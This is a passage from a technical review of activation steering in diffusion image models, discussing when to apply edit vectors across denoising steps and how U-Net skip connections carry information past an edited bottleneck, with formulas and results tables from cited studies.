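The layout of an image can be partly predicted from the bottleneck features while it can still be changed. Tinaz and colleagues used these features at the very first step to predict where the objects named in the prompt would be. The overlap between predicted and actual outlines, measured as shared area divided by combined area, was about 0.26, though some of this would occur by chance because objects tend to be near the centre. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle of the run. In the early stage, their edits still moved an object 80 per cent of the time, so a probe that successfully predicts layout doesn't show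 that it is too late to intervene. This is hardly surprising with DDIM, because the starting noise and the prompt together determine the whole picture, and in principle a good enough probe could predict all of it at the first step.

The predicted clean image $P_t$ shows an outline much earlier than the noisy image $x_t$ does, and then gains detail. The noisy image seems to hide a finished picture that gradually comes into view, because the noise in directions irrelevant to the image disappears only towards the end. In Wang and Vastola's theory, a feature with variance $\lambda$ appears in $P_t$ at about the step where $r_t=\sqrt\lambda$, which is $t=675$, 260 and 27 for the three variances in the table above. Wang and Vastola report a rough outline from the first step, whereas Tinaz and colleagues saw no visual clues at that step. Both could be right, since $P_t$ starts close to the average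 of all training images, and for a face model that average is itself a face.

"Changeable" is the hardest of the three to define. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) separates the time at which a run commits to one class from the time at which distinct alternatives first appear in the sampler's landscape. A run that would stay in its class if left alone may also still change when pushed. Gender in Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a likely example. In Li and Chen's test, pictures mostly kept it after noising for 80 of 100 steps, but Sammani and colleagues could often still change it with a new prompt around the middle of the run. Similarly, in the two-cluster example at $t=100$, the typical left-hand value has less than a 1 per cent chance of ending on the right after a push of 0.5, but is almost certain to end there after a push of 1.5. A deadline for an edit therefore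 means little unless we also know the edit's strength and how many steps it lasts.

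## Which steps should receive the vector, and should it change from step to step?

Kwon and colleagues use a formula to decide when an edit should stop. A run of Asyrp has three phases:

1. From $T$ down to a step called $t_{\text{edit}}$, the sampler adds the vector at every step.
2. From $t_{\text{edit}}$ to $t_{\text{boost}}$, ordinary DDIM continues without the vector.
3. From $t_{\text{boost}}$ to 0, the sampler also mixes in fresh random noise ($\eta=1$), which restores fine detail.

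### Where Asyrp stops editing

During an unedited run, the predicted clean image $P_t$ gradually resembles the original photograph $x$ more closely, so the LPIPS distance between the two falls. Kwon and colleagues wanted the shortest editing window that still changes the picture enough, so they end the editing phase when this distance reaches 0.33. By then, $P_t$ has nearly all the visual attributes of the original.

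Bigger changes get a lower threshold and therefore a longer window. If $\rho$ is the CLIP similarity of the two phrases that define the edit, the rule is

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,P_{t_{\text{edit}}})=0.33-0.33\,(1-\rho)=0.33\,\rho .$$

For the CelebA-HQ face model, this gives the following windows.

| Edit | Similarity $\rho$ | Threshold | $t_{\text{edit}}$ | Share of the run edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
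| Smiling | 0.899 | 0.30 | 513 | 49% |
| Neanderthal | 0.802 | 0.26 | 490 | 51% |
| Pixar style | 0.667 | 0.22 | 446 | 55% |
| Modigliani style | 0.565 | 0.19 | 403 | 60% |
| Self-portrait by Frida Kahlo | 0.443 | 0.15 | 321 | 68% |

The similarity of two phrases is only a rough guide to how much the picture has to change. The edit that makes a person bald gets only eight more steps than the one that makes them smile ($t_{\text{edit}}=505$), although it alters far more of the image.

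The boundary also depends on the model and its pictures. A smile in the painted portraits of MetFaces has almost the same threshold as a smile in a photograph, but there the rule gives $t_{\text{edit}}=320$. For churches the values lie between 301 and 371, and for dogs between 302 and 430. A cut-off of 500 therefore suits smiles in one face model and isn't a general constant. He and colleagues nevertheless use 500 as the threshold in CASL, which they also apply to churches and dogs. (The main text of their paper has CASL adding its shift once, but the supplement describes adding it at about 50 steps between $t=999$ and $t=500$. If the supplement is right, a single addition can't explain CASL's better identity scores.)

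For the second boundary, Kwon and colleagues compare the original with the noisy image $x_t$ itself to measure how much noise remains. Boosting starts when $\text{LPIPS}(x,x_t)=1.2$, which happens at $t=167$ for the face and dog models, 180 for MetFaces, 221 for bedrooms and 293 for churches. Starting earlier could improve the quality further, but the random noise would also begin to change the content. When a church is edited into a factory, editing ends at $t=301$ and boosting begins at 293, so the middle phase lasts only eight steps.

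The value of $t_{\text{boost}}$ matters little. Thresholds from 0.5 to about 1.3 gave similar pictures, and only the largest values caused problems. The choice of editing boundary matters more. If the editing window is too short, a face edited to smile hardly smiles, and edits such as "Pixar" still look like the model's training images. If the window is too long, the vector makes unnecessary changes and the image degrades.

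These tests rely on visual inspection and have two other limits. First, a longer window adds the vector more times, with 39 per cent more additions in the Kahlo window than in the smile window. Some of the damage from a long window may therefore come from adding too much of the vector overall, and a weaker vector might avoid it. Second, every window starts at $T$, so the tests show when to stop adding the vector but not when to start.

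BoundaryDiffusion, another editing method, changes the activations at a single step, $t=500$. In the comparison by He and colleagues, its smile edits kept the face closer to the original than Asyrp's did (face-recognition similarity of 0.56 against 0.24), but the smile was weaker. The CLIP score for "smiling" was 0.126 without an edit, 0.166 with BoundaryDiffusion and 0.192 with Asyrp. The two methods also find their directions differently, and BoundaryDiffusion edits the noisy image as well, so editing at a single step is only one possible reason for the differences.

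### A separate vector for each step, or one for all?

In place of the output of $f_t$, Kwon and colleagues also tried a mean vector for each step, averaged over $N=20$ images, and a global vector, averaged over the $T_e$ steps of the editing window as well:

$$\Delta h_t^{\text{mean}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta h_t^{(i)},\qquad \Delta h^{\text{global}}=\frac{1}{T_e}\sum_t\Delta h_t^{\text{mean}} .$$

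In a run of 1,000 steps, the mean vectors for a smile contain about 16 million numbers (487 steps of 32,768 each), while the global vector contains only 32,768. Edits within the training domain stay almost the same, but the global vector sometimes changes details such as the hair, so Kwon and colleagues rank it slightly below the vectors that vary by step. The global vector is also easier to optimise directly, because separate vectors take longer to train and need higher learning rates at the noisier steps.

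Kwon and colleagues suggest that edits outside the training domain differ more because they need longer windows, which include steps where a single vector fits less well. As evidence, they report that the Euclidean distance between $\Delta h_t$ and the global vector grows as denoising proceeds.

The distance from the average vector only grows across the window, which suggests that the early vectors resemble one another and the later ones differ from them. If the vectors drifted steadily in one direction, the distance would be smallest in the middle of the window and large at both ends. But the distance would also grow if the later vectors pointed the same way as the early ones and were longer. Measuring the cosine between the vectors would distinguish these two cases.

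If only the length changes, there is a simple remedy. Wang and colleagues keep one direction $v$ of length one and scale it by the size of the current activations:

$$h'=h+w\,\lVert h\rVert\,v .$$

The number $w$ then sets the strength relative to the activations, so the added vector grows or shrinks with them.

A single vector per layer can also work in a text-to-image model. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each probe learned to recognise an attribute such as gender at one layer and one step, and its weights became the steering vector for that layer and step. When they derived one vector per layer from five steps, the results for gender were nearly identical, with a fairness discrepancy of 0.08, compared with about 0.09 for the step-specific vectors. But all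 the prompts asked for pictures of people, so the result may not hold for more varied scenes.

A compromise is to use a few vectors, each covering a range of steps. In diffusion transformers, two such ranges retain 83 to 94 per cent of the energy that eight retain, according to *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), while *SHIFT* (2026) computes a vector at the first step and reuses it throughout.

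### Changing the number of steps

When Kwon and colleagues go from the $S=40$ steps of training to $\tilde S=1{,}000$, they shrink each addition of the vector in proportion:

$$\Delta\tilde h_t=\frac{S}{\tilde S}\,\Delta h_t=0.04\,\Delta h_t .$$

The 40-step run adds the smile vector about 20 times at full strength. The longer run adds it 487 times at 0.04 of that strength, which sums to 19.5, so the total push is nearly the same.

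Equal sums produce equal edits only under four conditions. The effect of a vector must be proportional to its length, so that 25 small additions have the same effect as one large one. The vectors at neighbouring steps must be similar, and $f_t$ must give sensible outputs at step numbers that weren't used in training. Finally, the network must respond in much the same way when the vector is added in small portions. The longer run processes the image again after each portion, so the network can strengthen or undo the change 25 times, compared with once in the shorter run.

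The rule also depends on shifting only $P_t$, as Asyrp does. In the earlier example with an unresponsive network, multiplying the 590 δ of the 500-step run by 0.04 gives 24 δ, close to the 25 δ of the 20-step run. If the shift enters both terms of the DDIM rule, the total doesn't depend on the number of steps, so applying the factor of 0.04 would make the edit 25 times too weak.

As evidence for the rule, Kwon and colleagues show smiles made with 40 steps and with 1,000. The expressions look similar, and the 1,000-step images are cleaner. The comparison is a useful check on all the assumptions together, but only for an edit already known to scale smoothly.

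### Methods that start late

Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, concentrate their steering on the last steps. They trained small networks to push Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL towards artistic styles such as Art Nouveau and ukiyo-e, with about 250 example pictures per style. In the default version, these networks turn the prompt into 16 numbers, and from those they compute a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each of nine blocks in the middle and the decoder. Each block's activations then change by

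$$\alpha\,g(t)\,\big(\gamma\odot\bar h+\beta\big),$$

where $\bar h$ stands for the normalised activations. The $\beta$ part is an ordinary steering vector, while the $\gamma$ part strengthens or weakens channels that are already active. The gate $g(t)$ follows an S-shaped curve. It stays low in the early steps and rises towards the end of the run, so the vector in effect changes its length from step to step.

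The gate is meant to protect the layout, which the early steps establish. Wu and Summa measured content preservation as the CLIP similarity between the steered and unsteered pictures. For Art Nouveau, this similarity fell from 0.974 at strength 0.5 to 0.867 at strength 1.5, while the gain in similarity to real Art Nouveau pictures rose from 0.0125 to 0.045. Without the gate, strong settings disrupted the content, and the trade-off between content and style was no longer monotonic.

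Removing the gate also increases the total steering, so this comparison has the same problem as Asyrp's tests of window length. The content measure also favours late steering, because a change near the end of the run can't alter the image much. Wu and Summa restrict their claims to artistic style and say that other targets, such as layout or the identity of an object, would need their own tests.

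Zaleska and colleagues leave the first 15 steps alone for a different reason. Their probes were less accurate there, so the probe weights would have made poor steering vectors. They also found that starting later preserved the picture's structure better while still changing a person's apparent age. Probe accuracy is a sensible test of the vector, but it doesn't show whether the picture can still change at a given step. Tinaz and colleagues, for example, moved objects most successfully in the early stage, when their features predicted the layout only roughly.

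### The step a vector comes from

A researcher can compute a vector at one denoising step and add it at others. Asyrp trains its vectors at the steps where it uses them. Wang and colleagues instead compute one direction from slightly noisy images and add it over a wide range of steps. For CIFAR-10, they compute it at a noise-to-image ratio $r_t$ of about 0.21, or roughly $t=60$.

They then varied the window in runs of 100 DDIM steps, using the same direction throughout. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the intended class, where chance is 10 per cent.

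| Steps that received the vector | Intended class |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 94.3% |
| First 50 | 24.2% |
| Last 50 | 90.2% |
| Last 30 | 75.6% |
| Last 20 | 60.8% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |

Steering the first 50 steps achieved little, although they cover almost the same range of step numbers as Asyrp's window for a smile. The vector came from the end of the run and may have been wrong for these early steps, so the result doesn't show that early steering fails for classes. By the formula for a single normal distribution, the same shift in the noise prediction would move a feature of variance 1 by 3.8 δ in the first half of the run and 1.9 δ in the second. An equal shift therefore shouldn't have a weaker effect early in the run, which makes a poor match between vector and step more likely.

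Measurements by Wang and colleagues point the same way. Directions from low noise levels agreed better with those from intermediate levels than with those from high ones. Their theory explains why. For two classes with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and a difference $\delta$ between their means, the best direction for telling them apart at step $t$ is

$$v_t\propto(\Sigma+r_t^2I)^{-1}\delta .$$

The earlier example had $\delta=(1,1)$ and variances of 9 and 1. At $r_t=0.21$, the formula gives a direction of about (0.12, 1), which gives little weight to the coordinate that varies a lot within each class. The direction has turned by only 5 degrees at $r_t=1$, or $t=260$, and by 25 degrees at $t=500$. At the start of the run it has turned by 38 degrees and is almost (1, 1). Strong noise makes the difference between the two variances negligible, so there is no longer a reason to discount the first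 coordinate. If both variances were equal, the direction wouldn't turn at all. The theory describes noisy images, and it applies to activations only if they behave similarly.

Matching the vector to the step isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues reached 13.4 per cent when they steered only in a narrow band near the noise level where they had computed the direction. By that point in denoising, the class was mostly settled, and the band was too short for the vector to have much effect.

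The noise level at which the direction was computed also mattered. Ratios from 0.6 to 2.0 (about $t=170$ to 395) worked well, whereas a ratio of 5.0 (about $t=565$) gave worse results. The source of the vector and the editing window were varied in separate experiments. The most informative combination to test would be a vector computed at high noise and added only in the first half of denoising.

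A vector for the early steps is harder to obtain than one for the late steps. Wang and colleagues found that probes could barely detect the class of a labelled photograph from its activations after strong noise was added. With activations recorded during actual denoising runs, a probe could predict the class of the finished picture even at high noise. Early vectors would therefore have to come from denoising runs, which means generating and labelling pictures for each new target. Wang and colleagues avoid this by correcting the predicted clean image directly in the early steps, using the average and principal components of the target class. Combining this correction with the steering vector raised accuracy from 94.8 to 96.6 per cent.

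Kouzelis and colleagues changed the source step and the edit step together. They took most of their directions at $t=0.6T$ but also found meaningful edits at other steps.

*Drag Your Noise* (2024) takes reuse further by replacing the bottleneck activations of all later steps with those from an early step. The reconstruction stayed good, which suggests that the early activations already hold what the later steps need from the bottleneck, though the later steps may instead make little use of it.

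### Do early and late windows conflict?

The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the step numbers. Shrinking a 256 × 256 picture to 32 × 32 by averaging blocks of 8 × 8 pixels keeps its coarse content but divides the noise by 8, because each new pixel averages 64 independent noise values. Coarse content therefore becomes visible at a much higher noise level in a large picture than in a small one. A CIFAR-10 picture at $r_t=3.4$ is comparable to a 256 × 256 face at $r_t=27$, which the face model reaches at about $t=810$.

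The table converts the windows this way. For Stable Diffusion, it treats the 64 × 64 latent as a shrunken picture, which is only roughly true. It also assumes a run of 50 steps, a number inferred from Zaleska and colleagues' report that using five steps made their method ten times faster.

| Edit | Size of image or latent | $r_t$ while steering | Comparable steps in the face model |
|---|---|---|---|
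| Smile (Asyrp) | 256 × 256 | 157 to 3.7 | 1000 to 513 |
| Pixar style (Asyrp) | 256 × 256 | 157 to 2.6 | 1000 to 446 |
| CIFAR-10 class, last 50 steps | 32 × 32 | 3.4 to 0 | 810 to 0 |
| Gender in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64 × 64 | about 3 to 0 | about 700 to 0 |

All four windows include roughly steps 700 to 513, when recognisable content forms. The methods differ mainly in whether they also steer before or after this range. Starting at $T$ lets the vector alter the layout, which a user may or may not want. Continuing to the end mainly affects texture. The first 300 steps of Asyrp's window may contribute little to adding a smile, but Kwon and colleagues never tested a later start.

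The remaining differences are partly due to the attributes being edited. In experiments that edited the noisy image at one step, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* found that changes at $T$ affected coarse features such as the colour and length of the hair, while changes at $0.5T$ affected make-up, wrinkles and facial expression. An expression can therefore still change at about the step where Asyrp stops editing it, so $t_{\text{edit}}$ marks a point where enough steering has taken place, not the last step at which the attribute can change.

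The Pixar style edit changes the shape of the face, and Kwon and colleagues begin it at the start of the run. Wu and Summa want to preserve the content, so for them "style" largely means colour and texture, which late steps can still change. Kwon and colleagues steer only the bottleneck, whose grid is too coarse to represent fine brushwork position by position, while Wu and Summa also steer decoder blocks with finer grids. Their success with late steering may depend on those blocks, so a vector at the bottleneck alone might not work as well in the same steps.

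## How do skip connections carry information past an edited bottleneck?

A toy decoder shows what an edit at the bottleneck can reach. Let it combine the bottleneck activations $h$ with a single skip feature map $s$:

$$\text{output}=Ah+Bs .$$

If a decoder combines the bottleneck features $h$ and the skip features $s$ linearly, its output is $Ah + Bs$. Adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ changes the output by $\alpha Av$ and leaves $Bs$ the same, however large $\alpha$ is. The first convolution after the bottleneck has this form, since convolving two stacks of channels together gives the same result as convolving each separately and adding the results. A real decoder also normalises its features, applies nonlinear functions and takes in more skip features at every finer resolution.

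Editing the bottleneck $h$ leaves the skip connections $s$ unchanged within the same denoising step, but the edit reaches them at the next step through the changed picture. Suppose two numbers describe a picture, one for the face and one for the background, and the encoder copies both into $h$ and $s$. The decoder takes 90 per cent of the face from $h$ and 10 per cent from $s$, and does the reverse for the background. Adding 1 to both entries of $h$ then changes the output by 0.9 for the face and 0.1 for the background. If the sampler moves the picture a fifth of the way towards the output, the picture changes by 0.18 and 0.02. At the next step the encoder reads this changed picture, so the skip connections' contribution to the output changes by 0.018 for both the face and the background.

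*STGAN* (2019) tested a GAN that edits faces with an encoder and a decoder in a single pass, rather than over a series of denoising steps. It compared versions with no skip connections, one, two and the full set. Each additional connection helped the GAN reproduce fine details of the input. One connection only slightly reduced the accuracy of most attribute edits, but several reduced it markedly.

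### Replacing the bottleneck

Adding a vector leaves most of the bottleneck's content in place, so replacing all of it is a stronger test. Haas and colleagues did this in the swap experiment mentioned earlier, keeping the starting noise and all the fresh noise the same. Gender moved to the other face, but the background stayed. They conclude that h-space is "not a complete latent representation" of the image, and illustrate this with one pair of faces.

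The sampling rule also carries $x_t$ from one step to the next, outside the network, so the swap doesn't prove that the skip connections alone preserve the background. But the skip connections must carry a lot of information, because the network has to output an estimate of the noise, which the bottleneck could hardly reproduce pixel by pixel. In the face model, the noise estimate has six times as many values as the bottleneck, and at high noise most of the estimate's values can't be predicted from their neighbours.

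A comparison of two transformers also suggests that skip connections matter most where a network narrows. In *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026), adding skip connections to a transformer that compresses its features in the middle improved the FID from 3.50 to 3.10. In a transformer of constant width, they made almost no difference (3.59 without, 3.63 with).

In *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (2023), Jeong, Kwon and Uh, who also developed Asyrp, inverted two real photographs, which they call the original and the content image. They then regenerated the original, replacing its bottleneck activations with the content image's. The result showed the person from the content image with the colours and background of the original, but it was badly distorted. Adding the content image's activations to the original's instead caused far less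 distortion.

### Keeping the bottleneck and the skip features consistent

Jeong and colleagues suspected that replacing the bottleneck breaks a relation between it and the skip features that the decoder also receives. They correlated the length of the bottleneck $h_t$ with the length of the matching skip features $g_t$ across many images. The correlation was above roughly 0.3 at most steps and strongly positive near the start of the run. It was about zero when they paired the bottleneck of one image with the skip features of another.

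The correlation between measurements from unrelated images is zero, as expected. The correlation within an image is more informative, but in the later steps it is only 0.3, so one length explains just 9 per cent of the variance in the other.

To preserve the relation, they blend the two sets of activations without changing the length of $h_t$. They first scale the content image's activations to the length of $h_t$ and call the result $c_t$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $h_t$ and $c_t$, spherical interpolation gives

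$$\tilde h_t=\frac{\sin((1-\gamma)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,h_t+\frac{\sin(\gamma\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,c_t ,$$

where $\gamma$ runs from 0 (only the original) to 1 (only the content image). Take two perpendicular vectors of length 1. Their sum has length 1.41 and the point halfway between them has length 0.71, but the spherical midpoint still has length 1.

Jeong and colleagues compared three ways of combining the activations on 5,000 pairs of CelebA-HQ faces. They measured how closely the result resembled the person in the content image (identity similarity) and how much its colours and textures differed from those of the original image (style loss).

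| Combination | FID | Identity similarity | Style loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 49.9 | 0.36 | 0.042 |
| Linear interpolation | 36.9 | 0.40 | 0.032 |
| Spherical interpolation | 32.1 | 0.44 | 0.031 |

Spherical interpolation did best on all three measures. Linear interpolation followed by rescaling to the original length gave similar pictures, so the length matters more than the exact path between the vectors. This is why Sun and colleagues later rotated $h_t$ instead of adding to it.

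The results don't show that the skip features are the reason. The decoder may simply work poorly when the bottleneck activations have an unusual length, regardless of what comes through the skip connections. Rescaling the blend to the length of $h_t$ from a third image could separate the two explanations, because that length would be normal for the model but wouldn't match the skip features.

Small amounts of injected content accumulate because each step starts from a picture that already contains some of it. If every injection survived intact into the next step, the original's share of the bottleneck would be multiplied by $1-\gamma$ each time. With $\gamma=0.1$, it would be 4 per cent after 30 injections. In practice, raising $\gamma$ above 0.6 did not further increase identity similarity and made the pictures worse.

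### Moving the edit into the noisy image

Even a blend of the right length comes with skip features from the unblended picture. The second part of the method, latent calibration, deals with this by changing the noisy image so that the unmodified network makes nearly the same prediction. Each calibrated step works as follows:

1. Run the U-Net on $x_t$ without the blend, giving the noise prediction $\epsilon$, and with the blend, giving $\tilde\epsilon$.
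2. Compute the predicted clean image from $\tilde\epsilon$ and rescale it to have the same contrast (standard deviation) as the unedited prediction. Call it $\tilde P_t$.
3. Build a new noisy image from this prediction:

$$x_t'=\sqrt{a_t}\,\tilde P_t+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\big[\epsilon+\omega(\tilde\epsilon-\epsilon)\big].$$

4. Run the U-Net on $x_t'$ without any edit and take an ordinary DDIM step.

The formula in step 3 rearranges the update that Jeong and colleagues give. It is the formula that mixes image and noise in training, with the edited prediction as the clean image. At $\omega=0$ the noise is the old estimate. At $\omega=1$ the formula returns $x_t$, apart from the rescaling, so the edit disappears. Jeong and colleagues use $\omega=0.3$. In step 4 the encoder computes both the bottleneck and the skip features from the same image, so the two match. The method needs three passes of the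 U-Net per step.

Calibration restored features of the original image such as make-up and hair colour. With a larger $\omega$, the result kept more of the original's style but looked less like the person in the content image, and the FID got worse.

Jeong and colleagues showed 50 people a total of 100 blended faces and asked them to choose which photograph each feature came from.

| Feature | Share of answers naming the content image |
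|---|---|
| Glasses | 94% |
| Jaw line | 75% |
| Nose | 72% |
| Expression | 63% |
| Eyes | 56% |
| Make-up | 9% |
| Skin colour | 6% |
| Hair colour | 4% |

Shapes mostly followed the bottleneck, and colours mostly followed the original. CLIP scores on 5,000 images showed a similar division, in which baldness and apparent age came from the content image, and beards and hairstyle came from the original. Calibration itself restores hair colour and make-up, so it probably contributed to the low figures for those two. But calibration can't fully explain them, because the original's colours also survived replacement without it.

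The division also depends on the kind of picture. The content image supplied the rough shape of the building in the church model and the layout of the room, including the position of the bed, in the bedroom model. So the rule that the bottleneck holds the object and the skip connections hold the background describes faces fairly well but is too simple in general.

### Removing blur at the bottleneck

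If colour and fine detail mostly bypass the bottleneck, a vector added there should control them poorly. Modi, Tomar and Aggarwal tested this in a 2026 workshop paper, *Guidance for Low-Level Perceptual Editing in Unconditional Diffusion Models*, using vectors for blur, low contrast and missing colour. They made degraded copies of up to 100 face photographs. Each vector is the mean difference between the bottleneck activations of the degraded and clean versions, scaled to length 1.

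They then tried two ways of making pictures sharper, more colourful or higher in contrast. The first, which they call standard patching, subtracts the degradation vector at the bottleneck with a strength of 75 and uses the resulting noise prediction. The second adds the vector with the same strength, which gives a deliberately degraded prediction $\tilde\epsilon$, and moves away from it:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon+w\,(\epsilon-\tilde\epsilon),\qquad w=2 .$$

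This is classifier-free guidance with the degraded pass replacing the pass without a prompt. The table compares the two methods over 10,000 faces per vector, each generated in 30 DDIM steps. The last three columns measure each property directly: the variance of an edge filter's output, the mean colour saturation and the spread of brightness.

| Target | FID, vector subtracted | FID, guidance | Property, unedited | Property, vector subtracted | Property, guidance |
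|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | +3.5% | −6.1% | 144 | 213 | 386 |
| Colour | +7.0% | −7.8% | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Contrast | +4.9% | −13.9% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Subtracting the vector worsened the FID in all three cases, by between 0.9 and 1.8 points from the unedited 25.4, although Modi and colleagues give no error margins. Guidance improved the FID. In a survey of 60 people, participants preferred guidance for sharpness in 76 per cent of comparisons.

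In the toy decoder, the two methods would differ only in strength. Subtraction would change the output by $-75Av$ and guidance by $-150Av$. If the real decoder behaved the same way, guidance should have had the same effects as subtraction, including the damage, but stronger. Instead, it had the opposite effect on the FID, so the decoder's nonlinearity matters here, unless the FID responds to strength in some odd way.

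### Why the sign matters

Modi and colleagues describe the nonlinearity with a Taylor expansion. Let $D$ be the decoder, $v$ the degradation vector, $\eta$ its strength (positive when they add it) and $J$ the derivative of the decoder's output with respect to the bottleneck:

$$D(h+\eta v)=D(h)+\eta Jv+R .$$

The term $\eta Jv$ is what a linear decoder would do, and $R$ is everything else. They measure the size of $R$ relative to the whole change:

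$$\rho=\frac{\lVert R\rVert}{\lVert\eta Jv+R\rVert}.$$

When the degradation vector was added, $\rho$ stayed below 1 throughout the run, but when it was subtracted, $\rho$ rose above 1 in the middle.

A one-dimensional example shows how the sign of the edit can matter so much. Suppose the decoder responds to an edit of strength $u$ with a change of $u+0.6u^2$. Adding the vector ($u=1$) gives $1+0.6=1.6$, and subtracting it ($u=-1$) gives $-1+0.6=-0.4$. The squared term is positive in both cases, so it increases the first change and cancels part of the second. The ratio $\rho$ is $0.6/1.6$, or about 0.4, in the first case and $0.6/0.4=1.5$ in the second. Guidance with $w=2$ moves the output by $-3.2$, eight times as far as subtraction, although both use the same vector at the same strength.

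Modi and colleagues read more into a ratio above 1 than the algebra supports. Squaring the definition shows that $\rho>1$ is equivalent to

$$\langle\eta Jv,R\rangle<-\tfrac12\lVert\eta Jv\rVert^2 ,$$

so the nonlinear part does oppose the linear one. They add that it must also be the larger of the two and that it inverts the intended change. The example is a counterexample to both claims, because there the nonlinear part is 0.6, the linear part is 1, and the edit still goes the intended way at 40 per cent of its strength. Their measurements also fit a weakened edit better than an inverted one, at least for sharpness, which rose from 144 to 213 under subtraction. (Artefacts may account for some of that rise, since they contain edges too.)

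The expansion describes the failure without explaining it. Modi and colleagues attribute it to the skip connections. The encoder has computed the skip features from an unsharpened picture, so an altered bottleneck disagrees with them, and the decoder has to reconcile the two. As evidence, they measured the entropy of the decoder's self-attention:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the weight that one position gives to position $i$. The entropy is zero if a position draws on a single other position. If it draws equally on all 256 positions of a 16 × 16 grid, the entropy is about 5.5. Subtracting the degradation vector gave higher entropy than adding it for all three vectors, so attention was more diffuse.

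If the bottleneck and the skip features conflicted, we would expect diffuse attention, but other causes could produce it too. The published curves compare subtraction only with addition, so they don't show which of the two departs from an unedited run. The two runs also process different pictures after the first edited step, so a damaged picture may be the cause of diffuse attention rather than its result. Interpretation is harder still because Modi and colleagues computed the vectors at $t=50$ and added them throughout the run, although their own measurements show that the bottleneck separates clean from degraded images best near the end.

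A more direct test would edit the skip features as well. The same pairs of photographs give a mean difference for every skip connection, which an experimenter could subtract along with the bottleneck vector. If the mismatch causes the damage, the pictures should improve and the entropy should fall. Measuring the entropy only at the first edited step, with the same $x_t$ in every condition, would also rule out the effect of damage from earlier steps.

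Results for other attributes offer some support for the mismatch explanation. Subtraction was stable for the smile and male gender vectors, and standard patching scored about as well as guidance on CLIP similarity (0.76 versus 0.73 for smiles, 0.74 versus 0.75 for "a man"). The bottleneck largely controls these attributes, so the skip features should conflict with them less.

### Attempts to edit both

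When Jeong and colleagues interpolated both the bottleneck and the skip features between the two photographs, the pictures no longer made sense. Injecting content into later layers produced artefacts, and interpolating the skip features there didn't remove them.

This is only weak evidence against the mismatch explanation. Skip features must carry information about the particular noise in $x_t$ to the decoder, and a second photograph's features correspond to different noise. Interpolating them probably makes the network predict noise that isn't in the image. A mean difference over 100 pairs would contain much less of any one image's noise, so the test proposed above might work even though interpolation failed.

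Work on image defects points to the same difficulty. In *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) damp activations that change abruptly from one denoising step to the next. These changes often accompany defects such as extra fingers. Damping at the bottleneck made the network's output steadier in the affected regions, but damping the skip features or the decoder's own features made it more erratic.

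One proposed explanation is that a correction in the shallow layers has to change the picture and its noise together, whereas the encoder's convolutions filter out much of the noise before the bottleneck. A convolution multiplies the standard deviation of independent noise by the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For example, averaging nine neighbouring values leaves a uniform area unchanged but cuts the noise's standard deviation to a third.

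An edit made before the bottleneck and skip paths separate can also affect both. This may be why Wang and colleagues were about twice as successful on CIFAR-10 when they steered the last encoder block as when they steered the bottleneck. They suggest that a vector added in the encoder block changes both the bottleneck and the skip features, while a vector added at the bottleneck is diluted by unedited skip features. Steering a decoder block, after the bottleneck has joined the skip features, produced the intended class in 95.4 per cent of images.

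Wang and colleagues name the bottleneck's smaller capacity as a second cause. The encoder block has four times as many positions as the bottleneck, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. A better test would add the vector only to the copy of the encoder block's output that goes to the bottleneck, leaving the skip connection's copy unchanged. The difference in effect between this edit and one that changes both copies would measure how much the bypass matters.

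### Rescaling the two paths

*FreeU* (Si, Huang and colleagues, 2023) changes the balance between the paths without steering towards anything in particular. Wherever the decoder joins its own features to a skip feature map, FreeU multiplies the decoder's features by $b$ and the skip features by $c$ (written $s$ in the paper). In the toy decoder, this gives $bAh+cBs$. Raising $b$ visibly improved pictures from Stable Diffusion, while changing $c$ alone made almost no difference.

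They explain this with a Fourier analysis, which splits an image or feature map into coarse and fine patterns. The skip features contained mostly fine patterns, and a larger $b$ reduced the fine patterns in the final image. They conclude that the decoder's main path does most of the denoising and that the skip connections can interfere with it. Noise also consists largely of fine patterns, so part of this result may reflect the noise that the skip connections have to carry.

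Multiplying everything by $b$ made textures too smooth, so the final method is more selective:

1. Average the decoder's features over all channels at each position, and rescale this map to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply half of the channels by a factor that rises with the map, from 1 at its lowest point to $b$ at its highest.
3. Multiply only the coarse patterns in the skip features by the skip factor, and leave the fine ones unchanged.

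In one study, 35 participants compared pairs of images generated from the same noise. FreeU received about 85 per cent of the votes for image quality and the same share for agreement with the prompt.

Lim and colleagues got a much less favourable result with SDXL. On 5,000 pictures, FreeU raised the FID from 18.9 to 31.2, and the CLIP similarity between the pictures with and without it was only 0.78. They describe the FreeU pictures as oversaturated, with simplified edges. The two results may be compatible, since people can prefer a vivid picture that looks less like the photographs used for the FID. The two studies also used different models, and Lim and colleagues were comparing FreeU with their own method.

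They also found that the skip factor matters more than Si and colleagues had reported. They left out the skip connections closest to the image because the output was too sensitive to them. Strengthening the skip features only in the middle and late steps made edges sharper, but strengthening them in the first 40 per cent of the run changed what the picture showed. Skip connections therefore carry more than fine detail. In Stable Diffusion, Schaerf and colleagues could change a picture's spatial structure by exchanging two of them.

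FreeU should also strengthen a steering vector, because in the toy decoder the factor $b$ multiplies $Av$ along with everything else from the bottleneck. Si and colleagues did not test FreeU with a steering vector.

### Training edits on the skip connections

The skip connections can also be the place for an edit. Jiang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *SCEdit*, first removed half of the skip connections from a trained Stable Diffusion model, and then all of them. The decoder's feature maps lost detailed structure in the first case and still more in the second. They then kept the model's weights frozen and added a small trainable module to each skip connection:

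$$s'=s+W_{\text{up}}\,\phi(W_{\text{down}}\,s).$$

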